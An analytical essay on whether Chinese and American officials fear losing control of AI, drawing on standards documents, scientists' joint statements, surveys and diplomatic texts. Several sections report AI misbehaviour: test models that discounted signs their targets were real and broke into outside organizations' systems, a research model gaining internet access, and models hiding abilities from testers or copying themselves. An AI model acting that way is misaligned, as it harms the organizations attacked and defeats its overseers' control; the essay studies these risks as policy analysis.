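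Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, argues that American policy concentrates resources on ever more capable models, while China treats general AI as infrastructure for the whole economy. His essay, published in the Tsinghua report *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), states that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. Individual officials have used it, however. *Chinese Assessments of AI* (Arcesati and Creemers) reports that Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister of science, spoke of AGI bringing about a new industrial revolution.

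Companies speak more openly about superintelligence. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said that AGI was only a beginning and the final goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on computing and AI over three years. Earlier in September, TC260 had warned in its second framework that AI might leap ahead and compete with humans for control. The framework's acknowledgments list Alibaba as a contributor.

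Wu may have been talking partly to investors, and his speech does not prove that Alibaba can do what he described. But the government did not publicly object, though it could easily have done so. Leaders who held the self-defeat belief would presumably have been alarmed when a Chinese company announced a plan to build a self-improving superintelligence. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports Qian's view that China is further along in self-improving AI than many in the West realize, partly because Chinese researchers describe the work in different terms.

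China's support for open-weight models is also hard to reconcile with a fear of losing control. Nobody can recall such a model once its developer has published it. TC260 itself notes that users can strip out an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot repair every copy. In Shanghai, Xi nevertheless encouraged open source, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its powerful Kimi K3 model the same week. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina that open source appeals to China because free Chinese models could make much of the world dependent on Chinese technology, especially while cheap American alternatives are scarce.

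Press reports suggest that Beijing may restrict foreign access to some Chinese open models. Arcesati is unsure whether the motive would be fear of misalignment or of giving away know-how. If Beijing also limited releases within China, that would be some evidence of fear of misalignment, since a government protecting only its know-how would let Chinese users keep their access.

### Real alarm, or little interest in superintelligence?

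The best evidence that the officials' alarm is real is that they express it to a domestic audience. TC260 released the 2025 edition of its framework during China's annual cybersecurity week, which Sheehan and Singer call a thoroughly domestic event, and launched the 2026 edition at the opening of the same annual event. A framework meant mainly for foreigners would more naturally have been launched at the United Nations, where China took a vague plan for international cooperation a week after the 2025 release. Thorbecke thinks the English version of the 2026 edition was clearly for Western readers, but the two earlier editions had English versions too. Chinese ministries and companies use the frameworks to write standards, so the frameworks probably reflect what the drafters believe.

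The concern has also grown as Chinese models have improved. Xiaomeng Lu observes that leaders used to mention safety near the end of a speech and treated the dangers of foundation models as remote while China's own models lagged. Now that Chinese systems are approaching the frontier, Xi gives safety a prominent place. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) find a similar pattern over a longer period, with policy swinging between control and growth as China's view of its technological and economic position has changed. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher quoted by The News International, sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government "than people might assume".

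Thorbecke quotes Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, suggesting that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks". If he is right that developers feel the risks only once they work at the frontier, China would become cautious only after it had caught up, when the race was closest.

There is also good evidence that Beijing is not very worried about superintelligence. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that AGI could escape control but gives the risk a medium-to-low priority because it thinks this is unlikely to happen soon. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua has elsewhere urged the two countries to address existential risks from AI, but when she wrote about the May 2026 summit, she singled out cyberattacks and biological weapons. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the same Tsinghua report, writes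 about military AI and fears a war that escalates too fast for commanders to stop. That is the danger he has in mind when he warns that China and the US could "win the race but lose security", although the phrase sounds like the self-defeat belief.

Worry about jobs has grown faster than worry about losing control of AI. The Carnegie researcher Matt Sheehan has twice asked small groups of influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks. The risk to jobs rose from sixth in early 2024 to second in early 2026 (Sheehan, *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*). Unemployment threatens a government much sooner than superintelligence does, and a government worried about jobs might slow factory automation without slowing AI research.

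Opinion among young educated Chinese was relaxed two years earlier. In April 2024 Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, the two universities that train much of China's elite. They found the following:

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 7% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% |
| The world should pause large AI systems for six months | 35% | 43% |
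| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 33% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 64% |
| AI will develop safely without US–China cooperation | 26% | 61% |

When the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans had also ranked it low in a similar poll, but more of them favored a pause (51 to 61 percent, depending on the survey). The students' main worry about AI was surveillance and loss of privacy. Most of the students still thought safety required cooperation with the US, so people can support an agreement without expecting extinction.

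The survey is now mainly of historical interest because the students answered before reasoning models, capable agents and the break-ins of 2026. They gave their WeChat identities to receive payment, which may have made some of them careful about political questions. Corvino and Li also replaced "transformative AI" with "frontier AI" because the first term did not translate well. Chinese public opinion of AI has stayed positive since then. In Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, cited in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with fewer than 45 percent of Americans. Xi therefore faces little public pressure to slow AI down, though he also depends less on public opinion than an American president does.

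TC260's experts appear to take the risk of runaway AI seriously, but the officials who set economic policy, who matter more to the race, have other priorities.

### Safety as an argument against export controls

Washington restricts China's access to advanced chips, and Beijing has an obvious interest in describing this as bad for global safety. Xi did so in Shanghai. Immediately after saying that AI must stay under human control, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) treated this objection as a main point of the speech. TC260 lists foreign export controls as a risk to AI safety because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. Safety in this sense includes China being able to buy what it needs to build more powerful AI.

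In September 2026, Amodei proposed that the world pace the development of frontier AI while keeping "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and continuing the chip controls. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause on American companies' terms. China's objections are weak evidence of how Beijing regards the danger itself, because even a very frightened Chinese government would have reason to reject a plan meant to keep it behind.

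Chinese state television set out two conditions for talks with Washington in late August or early September 2026. The two sides should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the US should first show that any rules also bind its own companies. The broadcaster singled out Anthropic for investigation and outside audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the second condition sounds harsher than it is, because American authorities were already investigating OpenAI and Illinois had already passed a law requiring audits. The broadcaster's post also raised the possibility of joint testing, and even regulation, of AI capabilities that could do serious harm, which Beijing would have had little need to offer if it only wanted the chip controls lifted.

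The bargaining motive explains much of what Chinese diplomats say abroad, including their appeals to developing countries that resent American dominance. It is a much weaker explanation of why a technical committee tells Chinese companies how models hide their abilities from testers.

### The party's own reason to be afraid

For the Chinese Communist Party, keeping AI under human control also means keeping it under party control. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from an Australian think tank, describes AI safety in China as political control and tests how Chinese models censor sensitive images. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University wrote in 2024 that China's first priority in managing AI was risk, particularly from undesirable content and other threats to the regime. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) finds the same emphasis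 on sovereignty and state control in the rules that China promotes abroad. If officials mean only party control, their fear of losing it gives them no reason to avoid superintelligence, since they may expect an obedient one to censor and police better than any earlier system.

Yet a party that cares above all about staying in power should be especially afraid of AI that nobody controls. According to Sheehan and Singer, the fear in the 2025 framework is that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue AI could threaten party rule by causing chaos across the country. The chaos could be far less severe than human extinction and still do this. A month without banks or electricity, for example, may anger people enough to bring down their rulers, even if the country can recover. In RAND's model, party leaders might therefore count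 an accident as a greater loss than a government that expects to lose power at the next election anyway would.

Hengesbaugh, a lawyer, adds that Chinese developers have personal reasons for caution. An executive whose agent broke into a government agency could face prosecution under the cybersecurity or counter-espionage laws. This may well make companies more careful about releasing agents, but it would do little to stop them from building a superintelligence if the party ordered it.

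The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing probably fears an American system most. On this view, Chinese leaders believe they have their own laboratories under control, but expect an American company to rush out a dangerous model under pressure from investors and competitors. In his article, Chen Yixin named American models as threats to Chinese infrastructure, which supports part of this argument, but he did not say that they might act on their own.

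A fear directed mainly at American AI would give Beijing a strong interest in an agreement, because controlling Chinese companies would not protect China from a system built in California. It would not necessarily make Beijing hold back, since, as in the earlier American example, leaders who trust their own engineers more than their rival's have more reason to race. Such leaders would most want the US to slow down while China continued, and US officials would find it hard to distinguish that preference from a wish to catch up.

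Beijing may soon have to decide whether to act on its fear of losing control of a Chinese model. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, predicted in June that China would match Anthropic's Mythos before the end of 2026. The authorities could license such a model, lock it down or let the company publish it. Restrictions alone would not show that Beijing fears runaway AI, because the risk of hackers using the model would be reason enough to impose them. Better evidence would be a rule that made Chinese companies prove they could control a model before training a stronger one, even if that meant falling further behind the United States.

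## How scientists and AI incidents have shaped official fear

Presidents and ministers get their beliefs about losing control of AI largely from scientists, companies and news of accidents. Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings since 2023, and in 2026 AI agents broke out of their tests, providing real examples of what the scientists had warned about. Some of these warnings clearly reached senior officials, but there is much less evidence that they changed an official's mind, partly because governments rarely explain why they have adopted a new phrase or policy.

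### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Most of the joint warnings come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Andrew Yao started these meetings in 2023 with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Each of the five meetings so far has ended with a signed statement. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists all the signatories for the first four, and the table gives a selection.

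| Meeting | Chinese signatories include | Western signatories include |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Yao, Zhang, Zeng Yi | Bengio, Russell, Max Tegmark |
| Beijing, March 10–11, 2024 | Yao, Zhang, Zeng, Xue Lan, Fu Ying | Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton |
| Venice, September 5–8, 2024 | Yao, Zhang, Zeng, Xue, Fu, Jie Tang (Z.ai) | Bengio, Russell, Hinton, Sam Bowman (Anthropic) |
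| Shanghai, July 22–25, 2025 | Yao, Zhang, Xue, Fu, Wei Kai (a state research academy) | Bengio, Russell, Hinton, Bowman, Dan Hendrycks |
| London, April 17–19, 2026 | Yao, Zhang | Bengio, Russell |

The scientists at Ditchley Park saw a serious risk that future AI "may escape human control altogether", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They asked governments to register the most capable models and be ready to shut down any system that crossed an agreed red line, along with all its copies.

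Five months later in Beijing, they proposed the five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Three concern control: AI should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, seek undue power, or consistently mislead its designers about whether it might cross a red line. The other two cover help with weapons of mass destruction and autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious losses.

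The Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), bears most directly on the race. It says that loss of control could be catastrophic "for all of humanity", which includes the country that built the AI. It calls on governments to keep safety research separate from their strategic competition and to fund ways of checking one another's claims. In the longer term, it calls for an international regime to prevent anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe. Such a regime would stop the race at some level of capability, whereas two governments could share safety research and keep racing.

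In Shanghai, the scientists wrote that some existing systems already showed the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. Concordia AI's newsletter *Special Edition* (2025) took this as a sign of greater urgency, since the earlier statements had placed the danger mostly in the future. Concordia AI's chief executive signed the Shanghai statement.

The London meeting was mainly about hackers and terrorists. The signatories expected that within a year, people with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states, and thought the US and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate against this. In the text printed in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), loss of control appears only in the closing paragraph, among the risks still ahead.

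Less than a month later, Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would agree on practices to keep powerful models from "non-state" actors. The London signatories had used the same term, but it is standard in security policy, and he may never have read their statement. If the scientists did influence the talks, their latest statement would have focused the two governments on misuse, which gives neither a reason to stop racing.

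### Calls to pause and to ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Zeng Yi, who studies AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of AI signed it. That May the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI lists Zeng among the signatories, who also included Altman and Amodei. The statement does not mention loss of control, so someone who mainly feared AI-designed viruses could sign it without thinking that a superintelligence would defeat its builder.

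The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Zeng later described the statement as a joint effort by himself, Xue Lan and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

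A month earlier, the chief executive of Alibaba had called superintelligence his company's final goal. Xue, who advises China's cabinet, was therefore asking to ban work that one of the country's largest companies had just announced. He and Zeng still held senior posts the following spring. Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting party guidelines but have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled its view. Xue and Zeng's freedom to support a ban suggests that Beijing had not yet taken a firm position on superintelligence, or did not think the question urgent.

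### What Yao, Zeng and Xue believe

Yao warned in June 2025 that large models "will deceive people" once they become intelligent enough, and he called for attention to existential risks. Zeng had already told the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in the short or long term, and that people might need decades to give a superintelligence practical reasons to protect them. He often says that a superintelligence may see people the way people see ants.

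On April 29, 2026, Zeng and Xue spoke by video from China on Bernie Sanders's Capitol Hill panel, alongside Tegmark and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Zeng said that nobody had scientific evidence or a practical method for keeping superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe. Citing Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing's work on the limits of proof, he said a completely safe AI might be mathematically impossible. Their results rule out a general method for deciding whether any given program is safe, but engineers can still sometimes prove that a particular program is. Zeng still hoped that people could eventually build a "super altruistic" superintelligence and live alongside it.

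Xue spoke more about the rivalry than the technology. He blamed weak international cooperation on uncertainty about the risks, slow governments, and geopolitics. He said "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe", but called the US–China race an "inaccurate narrative" because companies elsewhere might overtake both countries. That argument suits a Chinese adviser, since Washington justifies its chip controls partly by the race. He proposed "safe zones" for joint work, which Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) says would include shared risk monitoring and mutual recognition of safety standards.

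*The Washington Post* responded with an editorial calling Sanders's hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy, and Bessent was also hostile. AI was on the agenda for Trump and Xi's meeting that May, but the panel did not put it there. According to Responsible Statecraft, Sanders said at the event that he was "surprised and delighted" to see AI safety already included.

Some American readers suspect that Chinese scientists stage such warnings for foreigners. The Logogram essay calls this unlikely, because most of the statements in it come from Chinese speeches and articles that were not promoted in English. Some experts may still talk about safety to seem farsighted, and their views are not always clear. Huang, for example, signed the pause letter but later said the right response to a sharp spear was a stronger shield. Zhang Bo, a founder of Chinese AI research, said in 2022 that people had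 "already lost control" of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He was talking about unreliable neural networks, a much milder worry than Zeng's.

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) compared what experts and officials in the two countries had said by mid-2024. It found people in both countries who worried about intelligence explosions and AI that escapes human control. One group at Peking University had written that an intelligence explosion would "inevitably be catastrophic" by default. Only the Chinese material also treated politically forbidden content as a safety risk. The comparison is useful as history because it shows that people in both countries were describing these risks before capable agents existed. It cannot show how common the fear was or what anyone said in private, because Wasil and Durgin used only public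 sources and deliberately looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks.

### How the warnings reached officials

Scientists have had better access to officials in China. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organizers' account, describes meetings with senior Chinese officials after both the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues. In Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines and the officials "expressed enthusiasm". In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Ya-Qin Zhang claimed that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements in making policy. Zhang helped found the dialogues, so he has an interest in saying they influenced policy.

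Chinese standards offer some independent support for his claim. Six months after the Beijing meeting, TC260's first safety framework described a future AI that copies itself and seeks power, two of the things the scientists had wanted to prohibit. Wasil and Durgin also quote a 2024 TC260 document that told companies to be careful with models that can deceive people or replicate or modify themselves. The committee may have taken these ideas from the dialogues, or the committee and the scientists may both have taken them from earlier research abroad.

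In July 2025 Hinton, who had won a Nobel Prize the year before, met Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo, the party's 24 most senior officials. Yao also attended. Chen told the visitors that Shanghai was "coordinating development with safety", a standard phrase among Chinese officials. The official summary does not specify which dangers they discussed, but Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, as he did in his public speeches that week.

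Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, had briefed the whole Politburo on AI that April. At the Shanghai conference in July, he warned that once AI took charge of its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He argued that deploying AI faster might give a country a temporary strategic advantage but would probably weaken human oversight. The content of his April briefing is unknown, and he had not spoken publicly about these dangers before July, so he may not have raised them with the Politburo. If he did, China's leaders have heard much of the case against racing from an adviser they chose.

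In the United States, scientists' influence is clearest in Congress. Wasil and Durgin quote Representative Don Beyer, who said in 2024 that he could not ignore existential risk while thoughtful people "like Dr. Hinton" worried about it, even if the chance was one in a thousand. Sanders opened his panel's discussion with Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. Both men named a scientist as a reason for their concern, which almost no senior official in either country's executive branch has done.

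### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked into other organizations' systems. Anthropic described four cases in a September assessment. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their targets were real and recklessly pursued their tasks. Anthropic judged this behavior misaligned, though it found no attempt to hide it. Meta and Google also confirmed that models being tested had entered real companies' systems.

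These models were carrying out cybersecurity exercises in the wrong place, and their operators could still stop them. The incidents therefore support the fear of a single accident better than the fear of a superintelligence that defeats its builder. But they are relevant to the second fear too, because well-funded engineers wrongly believed they had isolated a model, and the same mistake with a far more capable system might be impossible to correct.

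TC260 gave the clearest official response. Changes to its September framework suggest that Chinese officials had studied the American incidents and revised what they told companies to guard against, but the officials did not ask companies to slow down.

In Washington, Bessent spoke of "non-state" actors in May and of uncontrolled AI agents by October. The incidents happened in between and may explain the change, although by then several AI executives had also warned about losing control. The incidents cannot have started the US–China talks or the US restrictions on model releases, because the two governments were already preparing to talk in May and Washington began restricting releases in June. But the Center for American Progress believes the shock of the incidents helped bring the governments into talks. Trump was still calling AI risk a hoax two months after the disclosures.

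After the Hugging Face incident, some members of Congress demanded hearings, and Sanders arranged a private bipartisan briefing for senators on September 16. The speakers were to include Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the incident (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). A week later Sanders and Greg Casar proposed their ban on superintelligence. Sanders had been calling AI an existential threat since at least April, so the incident gave him evidence for a belief he already held.

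### The employees' letter and the slowdowns

On July 29, 2026, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that they "could be close to automating AI research", and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* calls this request vague, and the signatories did not specify how the pacing would work. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

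The signatories asked for limits on their own industry, citing the intelligence explosion that could lead to superintelligence. Less than seven weeks later, TC260 expressed a similar worry about self-improving AI. But Zheng had made the same point in Shanghai a year earlier, so the committee did not need to learn it from American engineers. The Trump administration did not take up the request, and Bessent ruled out a pause in September.

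The companies have slowed down several times, but only briefly. After the July disclosures, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. In September Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown and Altman scaled back some of OpenAI's development, writing that no amount of American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness", according to ABC News. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and said no incident had prompted the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

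A company that gives up weeks of training probably believes at least some of what it says about the danger. But Beijing can learn little from these pauses about the American government, which ordered none of them. Trump condemned the executives' appeals, while Sacks and Bessent told companies they were free to slow down on their own. Leaving the decision to each company does not slow the race between governments, because a company that stops alone can expect its American and Chinese competitors to carry on.

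On September 23 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on the risks of AI. Kratsios used the briefing to oppose new international structures. Xi said at the White House the next day that AI must always remain "under human control", but he had already said so in July. Neither government appears to have changed its position because of the briefing. The Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, had a similar result. Zeng warned of extinction, and China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, warned that AI could become a runaway horse. Ambassadors usually arrive with prepared remarks, so Zeng probably did not inspire the image.

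### Showing Beijing the evidence

Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and is a former OpenAI board member, thinks Americans could influence China by honestly showing "what we're observing and what we're doing about it". She calls the Hugging Face attack "by far the most visceral evidence" so far of what losing control of AI could look like. The Center for American Progress proposed opening the September talks with a technical briefing on the attack and letting the Chinese side ask questions.

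An appeal for restraint requires Chinese leaders to trust an American's judgment, whereas their own engineers can examine a technical account. TC260's use of the incidents suggests that such an account can work even without a briefing. But Chinese officials who study the attack could conclude either that agents need better safeguards or that American companies are careless, and the second conclusion might give them more reason to race.

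The evidence would make restraint more attractive only if it showed why a Chinese laboratory could fail in the same way. Toner suggests that Americans also show what they are doing about the problem, which could give Beijing some confidence that the US would hold back too. A technical briefing would be less persuasive if the US then sped up its own development.

### Signatories without power

The people who sign these declarations do not decide how fast either country builds AI. Even the signatories who work at AI companies have stayed in the race. Jie Tang signed the Venice statement and now predicts that China will match Anthropic's Mythos by the end of 2026. Bowman works for Anthropic, which builds Mythos. The Chinese chief executives who signed the red lines in 2024 also kept running AI companies.

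However, some signatories are close to people with power. Xue and Zeng worked together on the committee that wrote China's AI governance principles, and Xue and Yao have leading roles in CnAISDA. Wei Kai's academy helps set China's AI standards and advises on policy. Their influence would appear first in technical documents, and it has appeared there. Scientists who fear superintelligence have no comparable route into the Trump administration, whose AI advisers come largely from industry. A shared belief among scientists is therefore some evidence of what Chinese regulators think, but very weak evidence of what Trump or Xi would do.

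### A trap, or an advertisement?

Chinese officials also have reasons to distrust American warnings about AI. Amodei has asked for both a slowdown and continued chip controls, so they could easily see his warnings as a plan to keep China behind. The warnings could also be marketing, since calling a model dangerous advertises how capable it is. Chinese officials have further reason for caution because Altman told American officials a false story about a Chinese AGI project in 2017.

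Marketing does not explain the incidents well. State attorneys general opened investigations of OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, which is a serious legal risk to take for publicity, and customers may avoid an AI company that cannot contain its own model. Yao and Zeng, who have no American product to sell, had given similar warnings well before these incidents.

The suspicion of a trap is harder to dispel because the danger can be real even if the people warning about it also want to stay ahead. Chinese leaders can therefore accept Amodei's evidence and still reject his terms.

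Chinese laboratories can at least check the technical claims themselves. In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, with help from Concordia AI, tested 18 leading models for dangerous abilities such as deception and self-replication. If a Chinese model broke out of a test in Shanghai, the party would not have to rely on an American company's account of the danger.

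## The 2023 and 2024 joint statements and human control of nuclear weapons

Before 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed on only a few texts about the dangers of AI. Such texts are better evidence of shared belief than speeches, because each government knows which words the other accepted. A 2023 declaration by 28 countries came closest to describing a misaligned AI. A year later the two presidents agreed on their own statement, but it was about who decides to use nuclear weapons.

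### The Bletchley Declaration

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. It said that the most capable AI might create substantial risks through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and that the harm could be serious or "even catastrophic".

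On paper, both governments accepted in 2023 that an AI system might do something its builders did not intend, and that the result might be catastrophic. This falls well short of the self-defeat belief. The signatories did not estimate how likely such a failure was or say whether people could recover from it. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. A government could have signed whether it expected faulty software or a machine takeover.

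The declaration also required very little of either government, and neither had to slow its work on AI. In the lines that MIRI quotes, the signatories agree that AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and that countries should deal with its risks together.

At the next summit in the series, held in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries, including the US, warned more specifically of AI that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. China did not sign. Its reasons were more likely diplomatic than doubt about the danger, since TC260 described a very similar one four months later. China had also said in October 2023 that it wanted countries to discuss an international AI institution within the United Nations, and the Seoul summit was not a UN meeting.

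### Seven hours in Geneva

Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, south of San Francisco, and agreed that their governments should hold talks about AI, which took place in Geneva in May 2024. The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours, and that both sides stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a computer starting a nuclear war.

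Four people who attended gave a less harmonious account two years later, in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (May 2026). They said the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials dismissed their concerns about runaway AI as academic, almost theoretical, and soon turned the conversation to export controls. This is consistent with the summaries the two governments issued at the time, in which Beijing objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and Washington objected to Chinese misuse of AI.

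Jake Sullivan gave the newspaper two explanations. He said Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. He also said they were not as "AGI-pilled" as the Americans, meaning that they did not expect AGI to transform everything, so they found misalignment a bit abstract and not very relevant to how China was using AI.

These explanations have different implications for the race, because officials who suspected a trap might have privately feared runaway AI, whereas those who found the danger abstract did not fear it. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that the Chinese side was as ignorant of the risks or as uninterested in AGI as it claimed. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely. The newspaper adds that Beijing has won concessions before by presenting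 itself as behind, for example when it joined the World Trade Organization.

Both explanations may be partly right, because different parts of the Chinese government knew different things. In March 2024, scientists had presented their red lines on self-copying and power-seeking AI to senior officials in Beijing. But the head of the foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese delegation in Geneva, and a diplomat in that job would know a lot about chip controls but perhaps very little about alignment. The choice of that official suggests Beijing saw the meeting mainly as a matter of relations with Washington.

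The Americans went home with reason to think that Beijing did not share their fear of runaway AI. In a coordination game, that impression is a reason to race even if it was wrong. The Chinese side had heard Americans profess this fear while restricting China's access to chips, but a government with no such fear might have done the same.

### The statement in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on November 16, 2024, nine weeks before Biden left office. Both "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The United States Institute of Peace said this was the first time China had made such a statement.

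Each government published its own summary of the meeting instead of signing a joint document. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, the Chinese summary echoed the American point about nuclear weapons. The American summary presents AI as one of several areas in which the two countries were managing their competition responsibly, while Han and Yang's report for Xinhua, China's state news agency, begins with the lessons Xi drew from the previous four years. One was that neither country should protect its lead by depriving the other of its legitimate right to develop. Xi then mentioned AI, along with climate change, as a global challenge that required the two to cooperate. A Chinese reader would therefore have seen a complaint that fits the chip controls before anything about safety.

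The exact American wording is modest:

- "Affirmed the need" expresses a shared opinion. The presidents did not promise to do anything by a certain date.
- "Maintain" implies that people already control the decision in both countries, so neither had to change its practice.
- "The decision to use" covers the final choice, but not the warnings and advice on which a president would base it.
- The sentence does not mention AI, which appears only in the sentences before and after it.

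The largest gap is that the Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind that decision. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, and a president with ten minutes to respond believed the report and ordered a launch, nobody would have broken the agreement, because a human made the decision. The US had already set itself a stricter rule. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* points to a national security memo from the month before, and the rules issued with that memo barred agencies from using AI to remove people from steps critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decision.

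The next sentence in the American summary is broader and weaker. The presidents stressed the need to consider the risks carefully and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which left each government to decide for itself what was prudent.

### Delegating a launch and losing control of one

The Lima statement expresses a shared view that leaders should not hand the launch decision to a machine. Both presidents could follow it and still lose their countries to a misaligned superintelligence, which would not need to be given that decision. Such a system might forge orders, deceive the officers who carry them out, or do enormous damage without using nuclear weapons.

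A leader with no fear of superintelligence would also have good reasons to agree to human control of nuclear weapons. Presidents generally want to decide for themselves whether to use them, and every military worries about accidents with unreliable software. The statement best fits one of the things officials may mean by losing control, a single dangerous incident. It is therefore poor evidence that either man held the self-defeat belief, and it did not limit how quickly either country could build AI.

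### Was it easy to grant?

Sullivan admits that the statement may look like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit", because hardly any reasonable person wants AI to control nuclear weapons, but he says that nothing on major security matters is easy to get from Beijing. The simple sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials were sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing would set China apart from a close partner. China has also long resisted formal nuclear talks with the US, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller. In Lima a reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently declined to sign a text from Seoul ruling out AI in nuclear launches. Asked why Beijing had changed its position, he said he could not speak for it.

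Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, describes an easier concession. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, he recalls that Beijing was at first unreceptive to American approaches on AI safety, partly because it was unhappy about export controls. It later saw that the world expected the two strongest countries to lead, and that discussing the subject had little downside for China. He was referring to AI safety talks in general, but his point applies especially well to the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, which required no new spending, inspections or delays.

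Both accounts can be true, because a government may resist an easy concession when it dislikes who is asking. A year of resistance shows that Beijing was reluctant to discuss nuclear weapons with Washington, but not that it wanted AI to control its missiles and had to give up the idea. If agreeing to the statement was a real concession at all, it was a diplomatic one, and it signaled a willingness to work with the US on military risks. A government that thought superintelligence was science fiction could have made the same concession.

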